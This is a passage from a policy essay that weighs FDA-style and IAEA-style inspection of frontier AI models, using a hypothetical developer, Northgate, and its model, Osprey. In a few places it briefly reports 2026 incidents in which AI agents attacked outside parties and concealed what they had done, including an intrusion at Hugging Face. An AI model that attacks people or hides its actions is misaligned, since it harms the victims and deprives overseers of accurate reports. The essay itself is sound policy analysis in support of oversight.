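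Critics objected that the decline had started before 1962 and had also happened in other countries. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain, which had tightened its rules less. During the 1960s the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. On that comparison, American regulation roughly doubled the research cost of a new drug, and something else caused the rest of the decline.

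Peltzman's count also included drugs that didn't work. The FDA later reviewed the drugs it had approved between 1938 and 1962 and found about a third of them ineffective. If that share applied to Peltzman's figures, companies had been introducing about 28 useful drugs a year before the law, not 42. Even if every later drug worked, the loss would still be large, at 12 useful drugs a year instead of 26.

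In 1973 the pharmacologist William Wardell showed that many new drugs had reached Britain well before the United States, a delay that became known as the "drug lag". *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a 2026 essay responding to Hassett, uses beta blockers as its main example. The FDA approved propranolol, a beta blocker, three years after Europe did, and took years longer to approve it for high blood pressure. The essay cites estimates that delays to beta blockers caused thousands of deaths a year. It argues that officials are too cautious because people blame them when a drug does harm, but not when patients die waiting for one.

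This is a good account of a regulator's incentives, and an AI body would probably have the same ones. But a fair estimate of the lag's effects also has to count the harmful drugs that arrived late or never. Britain began using another beta blocker, practolol, in 1970, and its maker largely withdrew it a few years later because it had damaged patients' eyes.

The drug lag also proved fixable. Nicholas Downing and colleagues (2012) found that from 2001 to 2010 the FDA's first reviews took a median of 303 days, compared with 366 at the European regulator. Most of the drugs that both approved reached American patients first.

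### Faster reviews and harm after approval

The FDA began approving drugs faster largely because a 1992 law let it charge drug companies fees. It used the money to hire reviewers, and promised to meet deadlines in return. The median approval time for standard new drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001, according to the Government Accountability Office.

Researchers disagree about whether the extra speed made drugs less safe. Ernst Berndt and colleagues (2005) found no significant rise in the share of drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons. But Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn (2008) found more withdrawals and serious warnings among drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline. FDA staff disputed some of the data, and Carpenter's team corrected errors. In 2012, Carpenter and others again linked approvals just before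 a deadline to later safety problems.

Both findings could be right. More reviewers can make the process faster without making it worse, while a deadline can push a tired team into a bad decision. An AI body should therefore hire its staff before it promises a deadline, and be able to extend that deadline when a specific problem remains unsolved.

An FDA scheme that began in 2025 aimed to cut reviews from 10–12 months to one or two for drugs that matched national priorities. The agency awarded 22 vouchers and had approved 12 of the drugs by November 2026, according to McGovern (2026), in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*. Several approvals came at least eight months early. Peter Stein, who once ran the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's *DIA*. Others worried that the scheme favoured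 companies that had met President Trump's demands, for example on prices. Reuters reported in November that the agency had shelved the scheme, but the health department denies this.

The scheme shows that very fast reviews are possible, but it is too early to know whether they were good. It also handled few drugs, and the FDA could hardly treat every application this way, because it has more than 1,000 vacancies after a mass departure of staff last year (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*).

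Even a careful review can miss a serious danger. The FDA approved Merck's painkiller Vioxx in 1999. A trial published the next year found more heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx than among those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that the difference arose because naproxen protected the heart. The FDA could not order a new label by itself, and the label carried no warning about the heart risk until April 2002. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after a placebo-controlled trial confirmed the danger. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues estimated that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

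In 2007 Congress let the FDA order label changes and further studies after it approves a drug. Companies have less reason to cooperate by then, because they are already selling the drug. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 31% of their commitments to do follow-up studies. An AI body that approved Osprey on condition that Northgate finish the safety work later might have the same problem.

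### Is an AI model enough like a drug?

Carpenter and Ezell ask what conditions make approval regulation feasible in medicine, and find that frontier AI lacks several of them. They take no position on whether the benefits of approval regulation in medicine outweigh its drawbacks.

A drug's molecule stays the same, so the FDA knows that data from thousands of patients all concern the product it is approving. Northgate and its customers can keep changing Osprey, so test results from March may describe a different product from the one in use in June. Abandoned drugs are also fairly harmless in storage, whereas somebody could steal an unreleased model and use it. Approval of AI models might therefore have to begin before training or internal use.

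Changing products are a serious but manageable problem. Drug companies change their manufacturing methods too, and the FDA sorts the changes by risk. A major change needs approval first, a moderate one needs advance or immediate notice, and a minor one goes into an annual report. An AI body could require approval before a developer starts a large new training run or weakens its filters, and ask only for a record of small repairs. The body would have to write the categories itself rather than leave them to developers, because Boeing badly misjudged which changes to MCAS mattered.

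**Deep uncertainty about harms** is harder to deal with. Drug reviewers mostly know what can go wrong. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, and doctors have good tests for liver damage and can estimate how often it will occur. Nobody can give reliable probabilities for many of AI's harms, and there may be some that nobody has imagined yet. Carpenter and Ezell compare AI tests to the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a bad enough fall in house prices.

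The FDA often relies on indirect measures, such as whether a tumour shrinks, because measuring survival would take too long. Researchers can later check whether patients whose tumours shrank lived longer. Osprey's score on a replica power network is also an indirect measure, but nobody has established how well such scores predict real attacks. Carpenter and Ezell consider the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk perhaps the greatest obstacle. The incidents of 2026 have reduced this obstacle slightly, since testers now know to look for agents that attack outsiders or conceal what they did. A body could reasonably veto a model over dangers like these.

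The third difficulty is that **the risks can spread**. A drug's harms fall mostly on the people who take it, but a model can harm people who have never used it, in countries that never approved it. A developer may also move to wherever the rules are weakest. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think common international rules matter much more for AI than for medicine. These problems make a single country's veto less effective, but the risk to non-users strengthens the case for having one, because they cannot weigh a model's risks for themselves as a patient can weigh a drug's. Countries will not necessarily race to weaken their rules. European drug regulation used to be laxer than American regulation and became more like it.

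The FDA also gets a lot of help from outside the agency. Doctors decide who should take a drug, and insurers can refuse to pay for it. Trials involve hospitals and outside scientists, so a company would struggle to develop and sell a new medicine secretly. An AI inspector would have little help of this kind, though companies that rent out computing power might notice a very large training run. The small number of frontier developers would also make its job easier.

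### What could an AI body borrow?

Carpenter and Ezell would build up to an approval system gradually, starting with registration, incident reports and better tests. American drug law developed this way, beginning in 1906 with power over products already on sale and reaching a full approval system in 1962. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that regulators who wait for experience may first learn from a catastrophe.

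The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, is more favourable. Its strongest argument is that the FDA created knowledge as well as checking it, because companies had little reason to find out how their drugs worked until they needed the evidence to sell them. A rule that made Northgate prove its claims could similarly lead to tests that nobody has yet had a reason to pay for.

The institute also wants evidence that AI systems are useful, because a regulator can't judge whether a risk is worth taking without knowing the benefit. Usefulness is easier to show for a program that reads X-rays than for Osprey, which has thousands of uses. The institute therefore thinks FDA-style approval suits particular applications best, and would require at least clear documentation for the general models they are built on. But approving applications would not have prevented the Hugging Face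 intrusion, which began with research models inside OpenAI. Many of the experts the institute consulted concluded that AI did not need an FDA, "at least not in that exact form".

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* rejects the FDA model altogether. It objects to the delays, and also argues that large companies can afford the paperwork but start-ups cannot, and that licensing AI would restrict speech. It prefers voluntary testing, common standards and a rapid response to concrete threats. These would preserve more of AI's benefits, but there were months of warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion, which is a reason to doubt that anyone would respond fast enough.

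### How long could a review take?

The same essay points out that developing a drug takes 10 to 15 years, while AI models "often come and go in just 10–15 months". The comparison exaggerates the regulator's part, because those years include discovering the drug and running the trials. The FDA's own review takes about ten months. A review that long would still take up two thirds of the life of a 15-month model and all of the life of a 10-month one.

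If every developer had to wait ten months for a review, each model's successor would be delayed too, so each model could stay on sale as long as before. Users would always have models ten months older than they would otherwise have. But developers outside the system would not wait, and the Chinese open-weight models that UK AISI tested were only four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking. By the end of a ten-month review, people might already be able to download a model as capable as the one under review.

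A workable review therefore has to take much less than four months. If it can take up no more than a tenth of a model's life, it must finish within 30 to 45 days. That is at least four times as long as UK AISI had with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and about as long as the FDA's fastest reviews.

The body could save more time by starting early. A 45-day review of Osprey could fit between the start of internal use in March and the planned release in June. Before internal use, inspectors might need only a week to check that the network was sealed and that staff could shut the model down. Northgate could then begin with a small group of users, as in a Phase I trial. If the main review found a specific danger, the body could take another 30 days to investigate it, so the longest normal review would last 75 days, or a quarter of a ten-month model's life.

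The body would not need very many reviewers. Suppose five developers each release four major models a year, and each review occupies ten specialists for six weeks. That is 1,200 weeks of work, or about 27 full-time specialists if each works 45 weeks a year. The body would need more than that in practice, because developers often release models at about the same time. It would also have to exempt minor updates from full review, because a developer that changed its model every three weeks would need a new six-week review before the last one had finished.

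## What would inspection cost in delay, competition and concentrated power?

Inspection would have drawbacks even if the inspectors were expert, honest and quick. Users would wait longer for some models, small companies might struggle to pay for audits, and officials would gain a power that a bad government could abuse.

### How much does regulation delay models?

Economists have measured the drug lag for decades, but there is far less evidence about delays in AI. The best comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI. The researchers checked whether 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026 reached the EU and Britain as soon as they reached the United States. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in Britain. Using public sources, the researchers tentatively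 attributed 56 of the 68 cases to regulation. In another nine, the main cause was something else, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support.

Smith cites the British figure as evidence that regulation already delays access to frontier models. It is weak evidence against inspection, because the main barrier was data protection law, especially the rules on training models with personal data. GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had caused delays, although the data end before the Commission could enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models.

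The count also gives minor releases the same weight as flagship models. Britain never had to wait for the model that ranked highest at the time. The EU waited once, for 71 days, for the web version of Claude 3 Opus, though European programmers could use the model through its API from the start. In the first five months of 2026, no public release reached either market late.

The study is more useful as evidence about how to regulate. Britain and the EU have similar data protection laws, but the EU had more delays, probably because its regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. Delays became rarer over time, perhaps partly because the rules became clearer. So a company may hold back a model because it doesn't know what a regulator will accept, even if no official is reviewing the model. An inspectorate could avoid some of that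 delay by publishing its criteria early.

John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, told Markeviciute (2026), in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, that policymakers should treat delayed access as one factor when they design AI rules. But the study cannot show how long an American inspectorate would delay American models. A developer can skip Britain and sell elsewhere, whereas a review at home could hold up the release everywhere.

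### When is a delay worth its cost?

Suppose a two-month review of Osprey, Northgate's model, would cost $200 million in lost benefits, and the harm at stake is a $10 billion cyberattack. The review is worthwhile if

*p* × $10 billion > $200 million

where *p* is the chance that the review averts the attack. The break-even point is therefore 2%.

The chance that Osprey would cause the attack must be higher than 2% for the review to be worthwhile, because inspectors may miss the danger or ministers may ignore their findings. If inspectors would find the problem half the time, and the government would act on 80% of those findings, the review breaks even when that chance is 5% (0.02 ÷ (0.5 × 0.8)).

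The answer changes enormously with the inputs:

| Cost of the delay | Harm of $1 billion | Harm of $10 billion | Harm of $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | 20% | 2% | 0.02% |
| $2 billion | Never worthwhile | 20% | 0.2% |

Both sides can reasonably dispute these numbers. Northgate's lost sales overstate the loss to society, since some customers will buy from a rival. But the sales figures also leave out benefits that Northgate can't charge for. Smith points to a flaw that researchers using OpenAI's tools found in October in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. Delaying a model that finds such flaws gives attackers more time to find them first, and nobody has a good estimate of the resulting harm.

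Doing most of the review while the model is in internal use would shorten the delay. If the review added a further month only when a result was suspicious, the break-even point would fall to about 1%.

The harm is even harder to estimate. Someone who takes a trillion-dollar catastrophe seriously can justify reviewing almost any model, because even a tiny probability is enough. A sceptic can fairly object that nobody has measured that probability, but the same objection applies to the sceptic's lower figure. The attack might also happen anyway with another model, in which case stopping Osprey would prevent much less than $10 billion of damage.

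More elaborate models have the same problem. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) compared four ways to release a model that can help both attackers and defenders, from controlled access to open weights with few restrictions. Each policy was best for some combination of the thirteen inputs he varied, and how often it was best depended strongly on the ranges he had chosen. A break-even calculation therefore can't settle the argument, but it does show that an inspectorate should record from the start how many days its reviews add and how often they find a serious problem that the developer had missed.

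### Do the rules protect large companies?

Some inspection costs are fixed. A company needs a safety framework, an auditor and staff to answer inspectors' questions however little it sells. If these cost $30 million a year, they take 0.15% of a company's revenue if it earns $20 billion, but 30% if it earns $100 million. A large developer can sincerely support regulation and still benefit when the rules keep rivals out. Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, warns that proposals from regulated companies "tend to set the bar where the proposer can clear it".

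The EU's data protection law, which took effect in 2018, provides some evidence that regulation can concentrate a market. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg (2023) studied the outside companies that supply websites with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. A week after enforcement began, websites used 15% fewer of these suppliers for EU visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17%. The overall effect faded by the end of 2018 but persisted in advertising, which regulators watched most closely.

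Legislators usually exempt smaller developers by setting a threshold. The House discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act covered developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. IAPP's *A view from DC a bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* reports that the draft would have subjected large developers to two audits a year and penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, whereas the state laws cap penalties at $1 million to $3 million.

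A single revenue threshold spares small companies but discourages them from growing past it. A developer with $490 million in revenue could cross the threshold by selling another $11 million of its product and take on $30 million in new costs. Duties that increase in several steps, as in the July version of the FRONTIER Act, reduce this problem.

A computing threshold follows the danger more closely, because it covers a powerful model whether or not the developer earns anything from it. The Senate's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would apply above 10²⁶ operations, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, so it would also cover a non-profit laboratory that trained such a model. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* puts the minimum penalty at $1 million a day and argues that this would hurt even the largest companies. That seems doubtful,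 because $365 million a year is less than 2% of turnover for a company that earns $20 billion. A small laboratory, however, could go bankrupt within weeks. A penalty tied to turnover or research spending would be fairer to small developers and would deter large ones better.

California's proposed Assure Act uses a threshold of more than $100 million a year in spending on frontier research. This is probably the best single test, because a company that spends that much can usually afford an evaluator. Compliance also costs little compared with the chips needed to train a frontier model, an expense that already keeps most companies out.

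Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, go further and argue for a new expert agency. They point out that markets such as search and app stores became highly concentrated while Congress left them largely unregulated, so leaving AI alone would not guarantee competition. Compliance costs could still do harm, particularly to developers just behind the frontier, many of which compete by publishing their models' weights.

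### Would inspection end open-weight models?

Soon after the SAFE AI Act's discussion draft appeared in December, critics objected that it would end the publication of open-weight models. The worry is understandable, because models would have to meet government safety standards before release and, as Hashim and colleagues report, developers would be liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties. Northgate can monitor and update a model on its own servers, but if it publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them can remove the filters, and Northgate may never know. Its lawyers might advise it never to publish weights, depending on how officials write the standards and how courts interpret the liability rule.

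The industry had already argued over this in July, when the Trump administration was considering limits on open-weight models. *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) reports that Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 250 other organisations signed a letter defending them. The letter argued that such models widen access, strengthen competition, give users more control and can improve security, and it asked for targeted measures against real risks. Mike Masnick of the technology site Techdirt recounts that OpenAI and Google signed a few days late, while Anthropic, which has never released an open-weight model, did not sign at first and instead defended its position publicly. Companies on both sides had money at stake, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models and Anthropic competes with those models.

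The best reply is that publication is permanent. Northgate can still publish Osprey's weights after a mistaken two-month delay, but nobody can undo a mistaken decision to allow publication. That is a strong argument for checking before publication, but a weaker one for a permanent ban, because withholding a model also harms people.

Commey shows how this can happen. Withholding a model delays only people who have no other way to get a similar one. A hostile state might steal the weights or build its own version, while the volunteers who maintain public software wait. In his baseline, sophisticated attackers take an average of 1.05 years to find a substitute, and ordinary defenders take 1.43. After one year, about 61% of the attackers would have one, compared with 50% of the defenders. Immediate publication would therefore give new access to a larger share of the defenders than of the sophisticated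 attackers. But it would also help unskilled criminals, who had little hope of getting a substitute, and that could easily outweigh the benefit. The waiting times are assumptions, and both groups might wait less, since Chinese open models trailed closed ones at hacking by four to seven months.

A compromise is to give selected defenders the model first and publish it later. Suppose defenders take three months on average to put it to use. On Commey's assumptions, a two-month head start gives a typical defender only a 45% chance of being ready before the model is published and before attackers have a substitute of their own. A six-month head start raises the chance to 74%. A short delay may therefore deprive the public of the model for two months while providing little protection.

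A carefully drafted inspection law could preserve much of the benefit of openness. Slater describes how open-source developers persuaded California's legislators to amend bills that assumed one company controls a product after distribution. An inspection law could similarly require tests before publication, including tests with the filters removed, without making the publisher responsible for every later copy. The 2025 Senate bill would count publishing weights as deployment but permit it if the developer cooperated with the federal programme.

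Large developers want an exemption from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes that, in return, they publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once each has passed an independent risk evaluation.

The institute also says that Chinese open-weight models are now the global default, so an American rule would miss many of the models that Americans use. Inspectors can download and test a Chinese model without anyone's permission, as UK AISI and CAISI have done, but they cannot interview the people who trained it, see the training records or prevent its publication. A government could order American cloud companies to stop hosting the model, which would inconvenience businesses but not a criminal with a private copy. Rules that stopped only American publication would leave users with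 foreign models that the institute says are easier to manipulate.

### What if the government abuses the power?

A government that can block models can use that power to favour its allies, punish its critics or keep the best models for itself. The Commerce Department acted against Anthropic's models in June, after the company's dispute with the Pentagon. Outsiders could not rule out retaliation because the government had not published its criteria.

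If intelligence officers could use Osprey while the public waited for it, they would have a reason to prolong the review. The US National Security Agency reportedly exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years before it warned the company. Hackers obtained the agency's tool and published it, and others used it in the WannaCry attack of May 2017, which disrupted hospitals across England. A model that finds hundreds of such flaws would be far more tempting to keep secret.

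**Published criteria** would make favouritism easier to detect. Suppose Northgate's chief executive criticises the president, and a week later the body blocks Northgate's model, Osprey. If the body must publish the test result at which it intervenes and its reasons for each decision, Northgate can point to a rival whose model did worse and still went on sale. The criteria must be fairly specific, because an official could apply a vague one, such as "unacceptably dangerous", to almost any model.

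Courts can make officials defend a decision with evidence. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise due process, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. But judges often defer to the executive on national security, and a company that depends on government contracts may prefer not to sue.

This is one reason legislators need their own information. A committee with security clearance could receive a list of every model the body had blocked, delayed or cleared, including any that a developer held back after an informal request. Legislators also need time to examine the powers before granting them. Smith thinks they lacked that time with Britain's October clause.

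Keeping inspection separate from the military would require a clearer division than the United States has now. The director of national intelligence leads the White House's SI Force, and the 2025 Senate bill would put testing in the Department of Energy, which also maintains the country's nuclear weapons. The Department of Commerce would be a better choice. Its inspectors would still need classified knowledge for some tests, so the law could let intelligence agencies send them information but forbid the inspectors to send back models or details of unfixed flaws. The inspectors would instead report each flaw to whoever could fix it. These rules would be hard to enforce, especially if staff moved between the agencies.

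None of these limits would reliably stop a government willing to break the law. But the American government blocked models in 2026 without an inspection statute, and a narrow statute would probably make abuse harder than it is today. The objection is more serious in a country where officials don't yet have such power, because the statute would give it to them.

### Could society prepare for harm instead?

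Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offer the best-known alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to transform society as electricity and the internet did, through gradual adoption that people can steer. They therefore think governments should mainly invest in resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, and regulate how people use AI.

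Narayanan and Kapoor use phishing, or fraudulent email, to explain why they doubt controls on models. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the user is a salesperson or a thief. Email filters and web browsers can check where the message came from and where its links lead, so they can stop the fraud more effectively. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that restricting powerful models to a few companies makes society fragile, because everyone then depends on those companies' defences.

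The incidents of 2026 give this argument some support. In both the Hugging Face breach and UK AISI's Mythos 5 test, the people under attack noticed something that the testers had missed. Paying more people to maintain and defend public software would also help against criminals, without delaying any models.

But resilience did not prevent the intrusion at Hugging Face, a technology company with more expertise than most victims would have. Rules about use would not have prevented it either. In *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, MacCarthy and Beier (2026) emphasise that the summer's attacks, which also hit government websites in Australia and the United States, happened during research and testing. The companies had not yet released the models, so there was no customer use to regulate. They want policymakers to oversee the creation of scientific protocols for AI research. Such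 protocols are much closer than rules about use to what an inspector would check. Resilience is also least reassuring for harms that spread faster than people can respond, such as an engineered disease.

Much of the conflict disappears if inspectors mainly gather information. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves support incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. Compromise is hardest on open-weight releases, which they favour as a source of competition and resilience, while acknowledging that such releases could make a superintelligent system harder to control. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) explains why it is difficult to find a middle ground between their view and that of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly becomes superintelligent. An inspectorate can study Osprey without choosing between these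 views, but when Northgate asks to publish the weights, it has to decide whether to risk losing competition and resilience or risk making a superintelligent system harder to control.

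## What does nuclear inspection show?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the usual model for an international AI inspectorate. Its inspectors are very good at checking a country's declarations, and since the 1990s they have become much better at finding hidden nuclear activities. But they cannot enter a site if the country refuses, and the agency has little power to punish a country that cheats.

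### The Baruch Plan

Governments first considered a system of control much stronger than inspection. In early 1946 a US government committee under Dean Acheson asked a panel of advisers, led by David Lilienthal, how the world could control atomic energy. The panel concluded that inspection alone would fail. If countries could legally own plants that made bomb material, inspectors would have to track every kilogram and guess at each owner's intentions.

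The Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed an international authority that would own the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants itself. Countries could carry out safer activities under licence. This would make the inspectors' job far easier, because any enrichment plant the authority did not own would be a violation, whatever its owner said it was for. The panel also thought that good scientists would rather join a body that did its own research than one that only policed other people's.

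President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations that June. Baruch added swift punishment for violators, which no country could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted bombs banned first and controls set up later, and it refused to give up its veto. In December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without them. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

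Baruch's terms made agreement harder, but milder terms would probably have failed too, since Stalin was already building a bomb and did not want foreign inspectors in the Soviet Union. Any plan also had to settle which side would take the first risk. The United States and China would face the same difficulty if they tried to give one joint laboratory a monopoly on the most dangerous AI research, an idea that Wasil (2024) discusses in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*.

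### How inspectors check a declaration

The IAEA, founded in 1957, got a narrower job. Most of its inspection work comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968. Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and kept the right to use nuclear technology peacefully. They had to accept a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities.

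Under a nuclear safeguards agreement, a country declares how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors compare the declaration with each plant's records, then count, weigh and sample the material. They seal containers and install cameras so they don't have to measure everything again on the next visit. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that inspectors concentrate on uranium and plutonium because getting enough of the right material is the hardest step in making a bomb. Both metals are also fairly rare and give off radiation, which makes them unusually easy to track.

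The basic calculation is

*missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg, ships 150 kg and ends with 541 kg. It should have 550 kg, so 9 kg is missing. That is more than a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which somebody might make a first bomb. The IAEA sets this at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. (Uranium-235 is the form of uranium that sustains a nuclear explosion, and enrichment raises its share.)

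Inspectors also have to notice missing material early enough for governments to act. The agency aims to detect missing plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month, because a country could turn it into a bomb quickly. It allows about a year for low-enriched uranium, which would need much more work.

Measurements are never exact, and the errors matter most at the largest plants. A plant that extracts plutonium from used fuel may handle 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. An error of 1% is then 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. At such plants, inspectors rely heavily on cameras, seals and frequent checks as well as the annual balance.

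### Finding what a country has hidden

Careful accounting does not reveal a plant that inspectors don't know about. During the 1980s, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared material at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go almost anywhere in the country, and they uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place in other buildings at Tuwaitha. The earlier inspectors' measurements were correct, but they had looked only where the agreement normally allowed.

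The agency already had one way to inspect elsewhere. Under a comprehensive agreement, it can request a **special inspection** if it cannot otherwise verify a country's nuclear material. However, such a request amounts to an accusation, and the country can still refuse access.

North Korea refused an inspection in 1993. It had declared that it separated plutonium only once, in 1990, and obtained less than 100 grams. Inspectors tested samples for americium, which builds up in plutonium as it ages and so shows when the plutonium was last purified. The results suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium several times. American satellite photographs also showed two places that looked like hidden stores of nuclear waste.

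In February 1993 the agency asked to inspect both places. North Korea refused, and in March it announced it would leave the treaty. The IAEA's board reported the country to the Security Council, which called for cooperation but imposed no sanctions. A deal with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium production from 1994 until the end of 2002, when the deal collapsed and North Korea expelled the inspectors. It tested a bomb in October 2006, 13 years after inspectors had caught the false declaration.

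These two cases led the agency to introduce the **Additional Protocol** in 1997, an optional extra agreement for countries. A country that accepts it must also declare things such as uranium mines, factories that make enrichment equipment, and some research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site, sometimes at two hours' notice, and can ask to take samples elsewhere. Because these visits are routine, requesting one is much less of an accusation.

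Baker finds no known major failure among countries with both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol, whereas the older system repeatedly missed undeclared plants. That record is impressive, but there have been at most a few known attempts to cheat, and a government that plans to cheat can decline the protocol. The agency also depends on tips from national intelligence services to find suspicious sites. An AI inspectorate would also need the right to visit undeclared sites and a way to find them, such as chip sales records or whistleblowers.

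### Iran

The IAEA has been in dispute with Iran, on and off, for more than 20 years. Iran started a secret nuclear programme around the turn of the century. Wasil recounts that Iranian whistleblowers exposed it, and that inspectors then found Iran in violation of the treaty. The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006. The Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and imposed a series of sanctions when it did not, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The sanctions led to negotiations, and in 2015 Iran agreed to limit its programme and accept extensive inspections in return for sanctions relief. Inspection backed by sanctions worked for a while, but the United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions, and Iran later exceeded the deal's limits.

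In June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement because Iran had failed for more than six years to resolve the agency's concerns, including uranium traces at undeclared sites. On 12 June Iran told the agency about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency still does not know exactly where the Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

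Iran has not let inspectors back into any of the bombed sites. According to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), the agency can no longer verify a stockpile of 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. At 60%, it would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors should normally check such material every month but have not seen it for about a year and a half. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that they inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the quarter before the board's November 2026 meeting.

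Iran blames the war for inspectors' lack of access. In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, its ambassador, Najafi (2026), argued that no country can give safe access to sites under attack, and that the agency had itself withdrawn its inspectors for safety reasons. He added that the agency had never reported the diversion of even "one gram" of material. The safety argument is reasonable during attacks but weaker when the fighting pauses, and the agency says that no technical or safety reason now keeps inspectors out, according to *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (Farrey, 2026). The war also cannot explain why Iran failed to account for the uranium traces in the years before it.

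Iran told the agency in November that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the United States was threatening further attacks. Iran also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and stressed that the agency must keep what it learns confidential. A government that declares its data centres to AI inspectors could likewise fear that it is giving its enemies a list of targets.

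Farrey identifies another gap that an AI law could avoid. Iran is not applying a rule that requires countries to give the agency a new plant's design as soon as they decide to build it. Under the older rule, countries could wait until shortly before nuclear material arrived. If an AI law required companies to give notice before building a very large data centre, inspectors would have more time to prepare and to ask what the centre was for.

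### Who can make a country comply?

The IAEA's board can cut off a country's technical help, but its main response to a violation is to report it to the Security Council. The agency's statute required the board to report its June 2025 finding against Iran. The board repeatedly delayed doing so to give Iran more time, as the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) recounts. On 9 September 2026 the board voted to report Iran, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026).

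The Council can order sanctions that bind every country, but any of its five permanent members can veto them. Eight days after the board's vote, Russia and China vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts that monitored sanctions on Iran, although 11 of the Council's 15 members voted in favour, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026).

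Security Council members disagree about whether UN sanctions on Iran are in force. The UN Secretariat considers that they returned in September 2025, after Britain, France and Germany invoked a clause in the 2015 nuclear deal. Russia and China say the clause never took effect. China also blames the United States for abandoning the deal and bombing Iran during negotiations, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026).

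Powerful countries can also ignore a finding that another country is complying. In March 2003 the head of the IAEA told the UN Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The United States and Britain invaded less than two weeks later, partly over Iraq's alleged weapons. Their own investigators later found no revived programme either.

Still, when a government refuses to answer an inspector's questions, a later government may answer them. Syria's new government is now helping the agency resolve issues that had been open for 15 years, according to *Syria* (Farrey, 2026).

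The five permanent members of the UN Security Council (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) are also the five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states. They accept IAEA inspection voluntarily and can choose which civilian plants to offer. The rules are therefore strictest for countries without nuclear weapons.

For AI, this is the worst part of the system to copy. The United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, could each veto any penalty. An AI agency with the same rules could inspect every large data centre in Brazil but could visit Northgate in California only if the American government agreed.

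### Is there anything to weigh?

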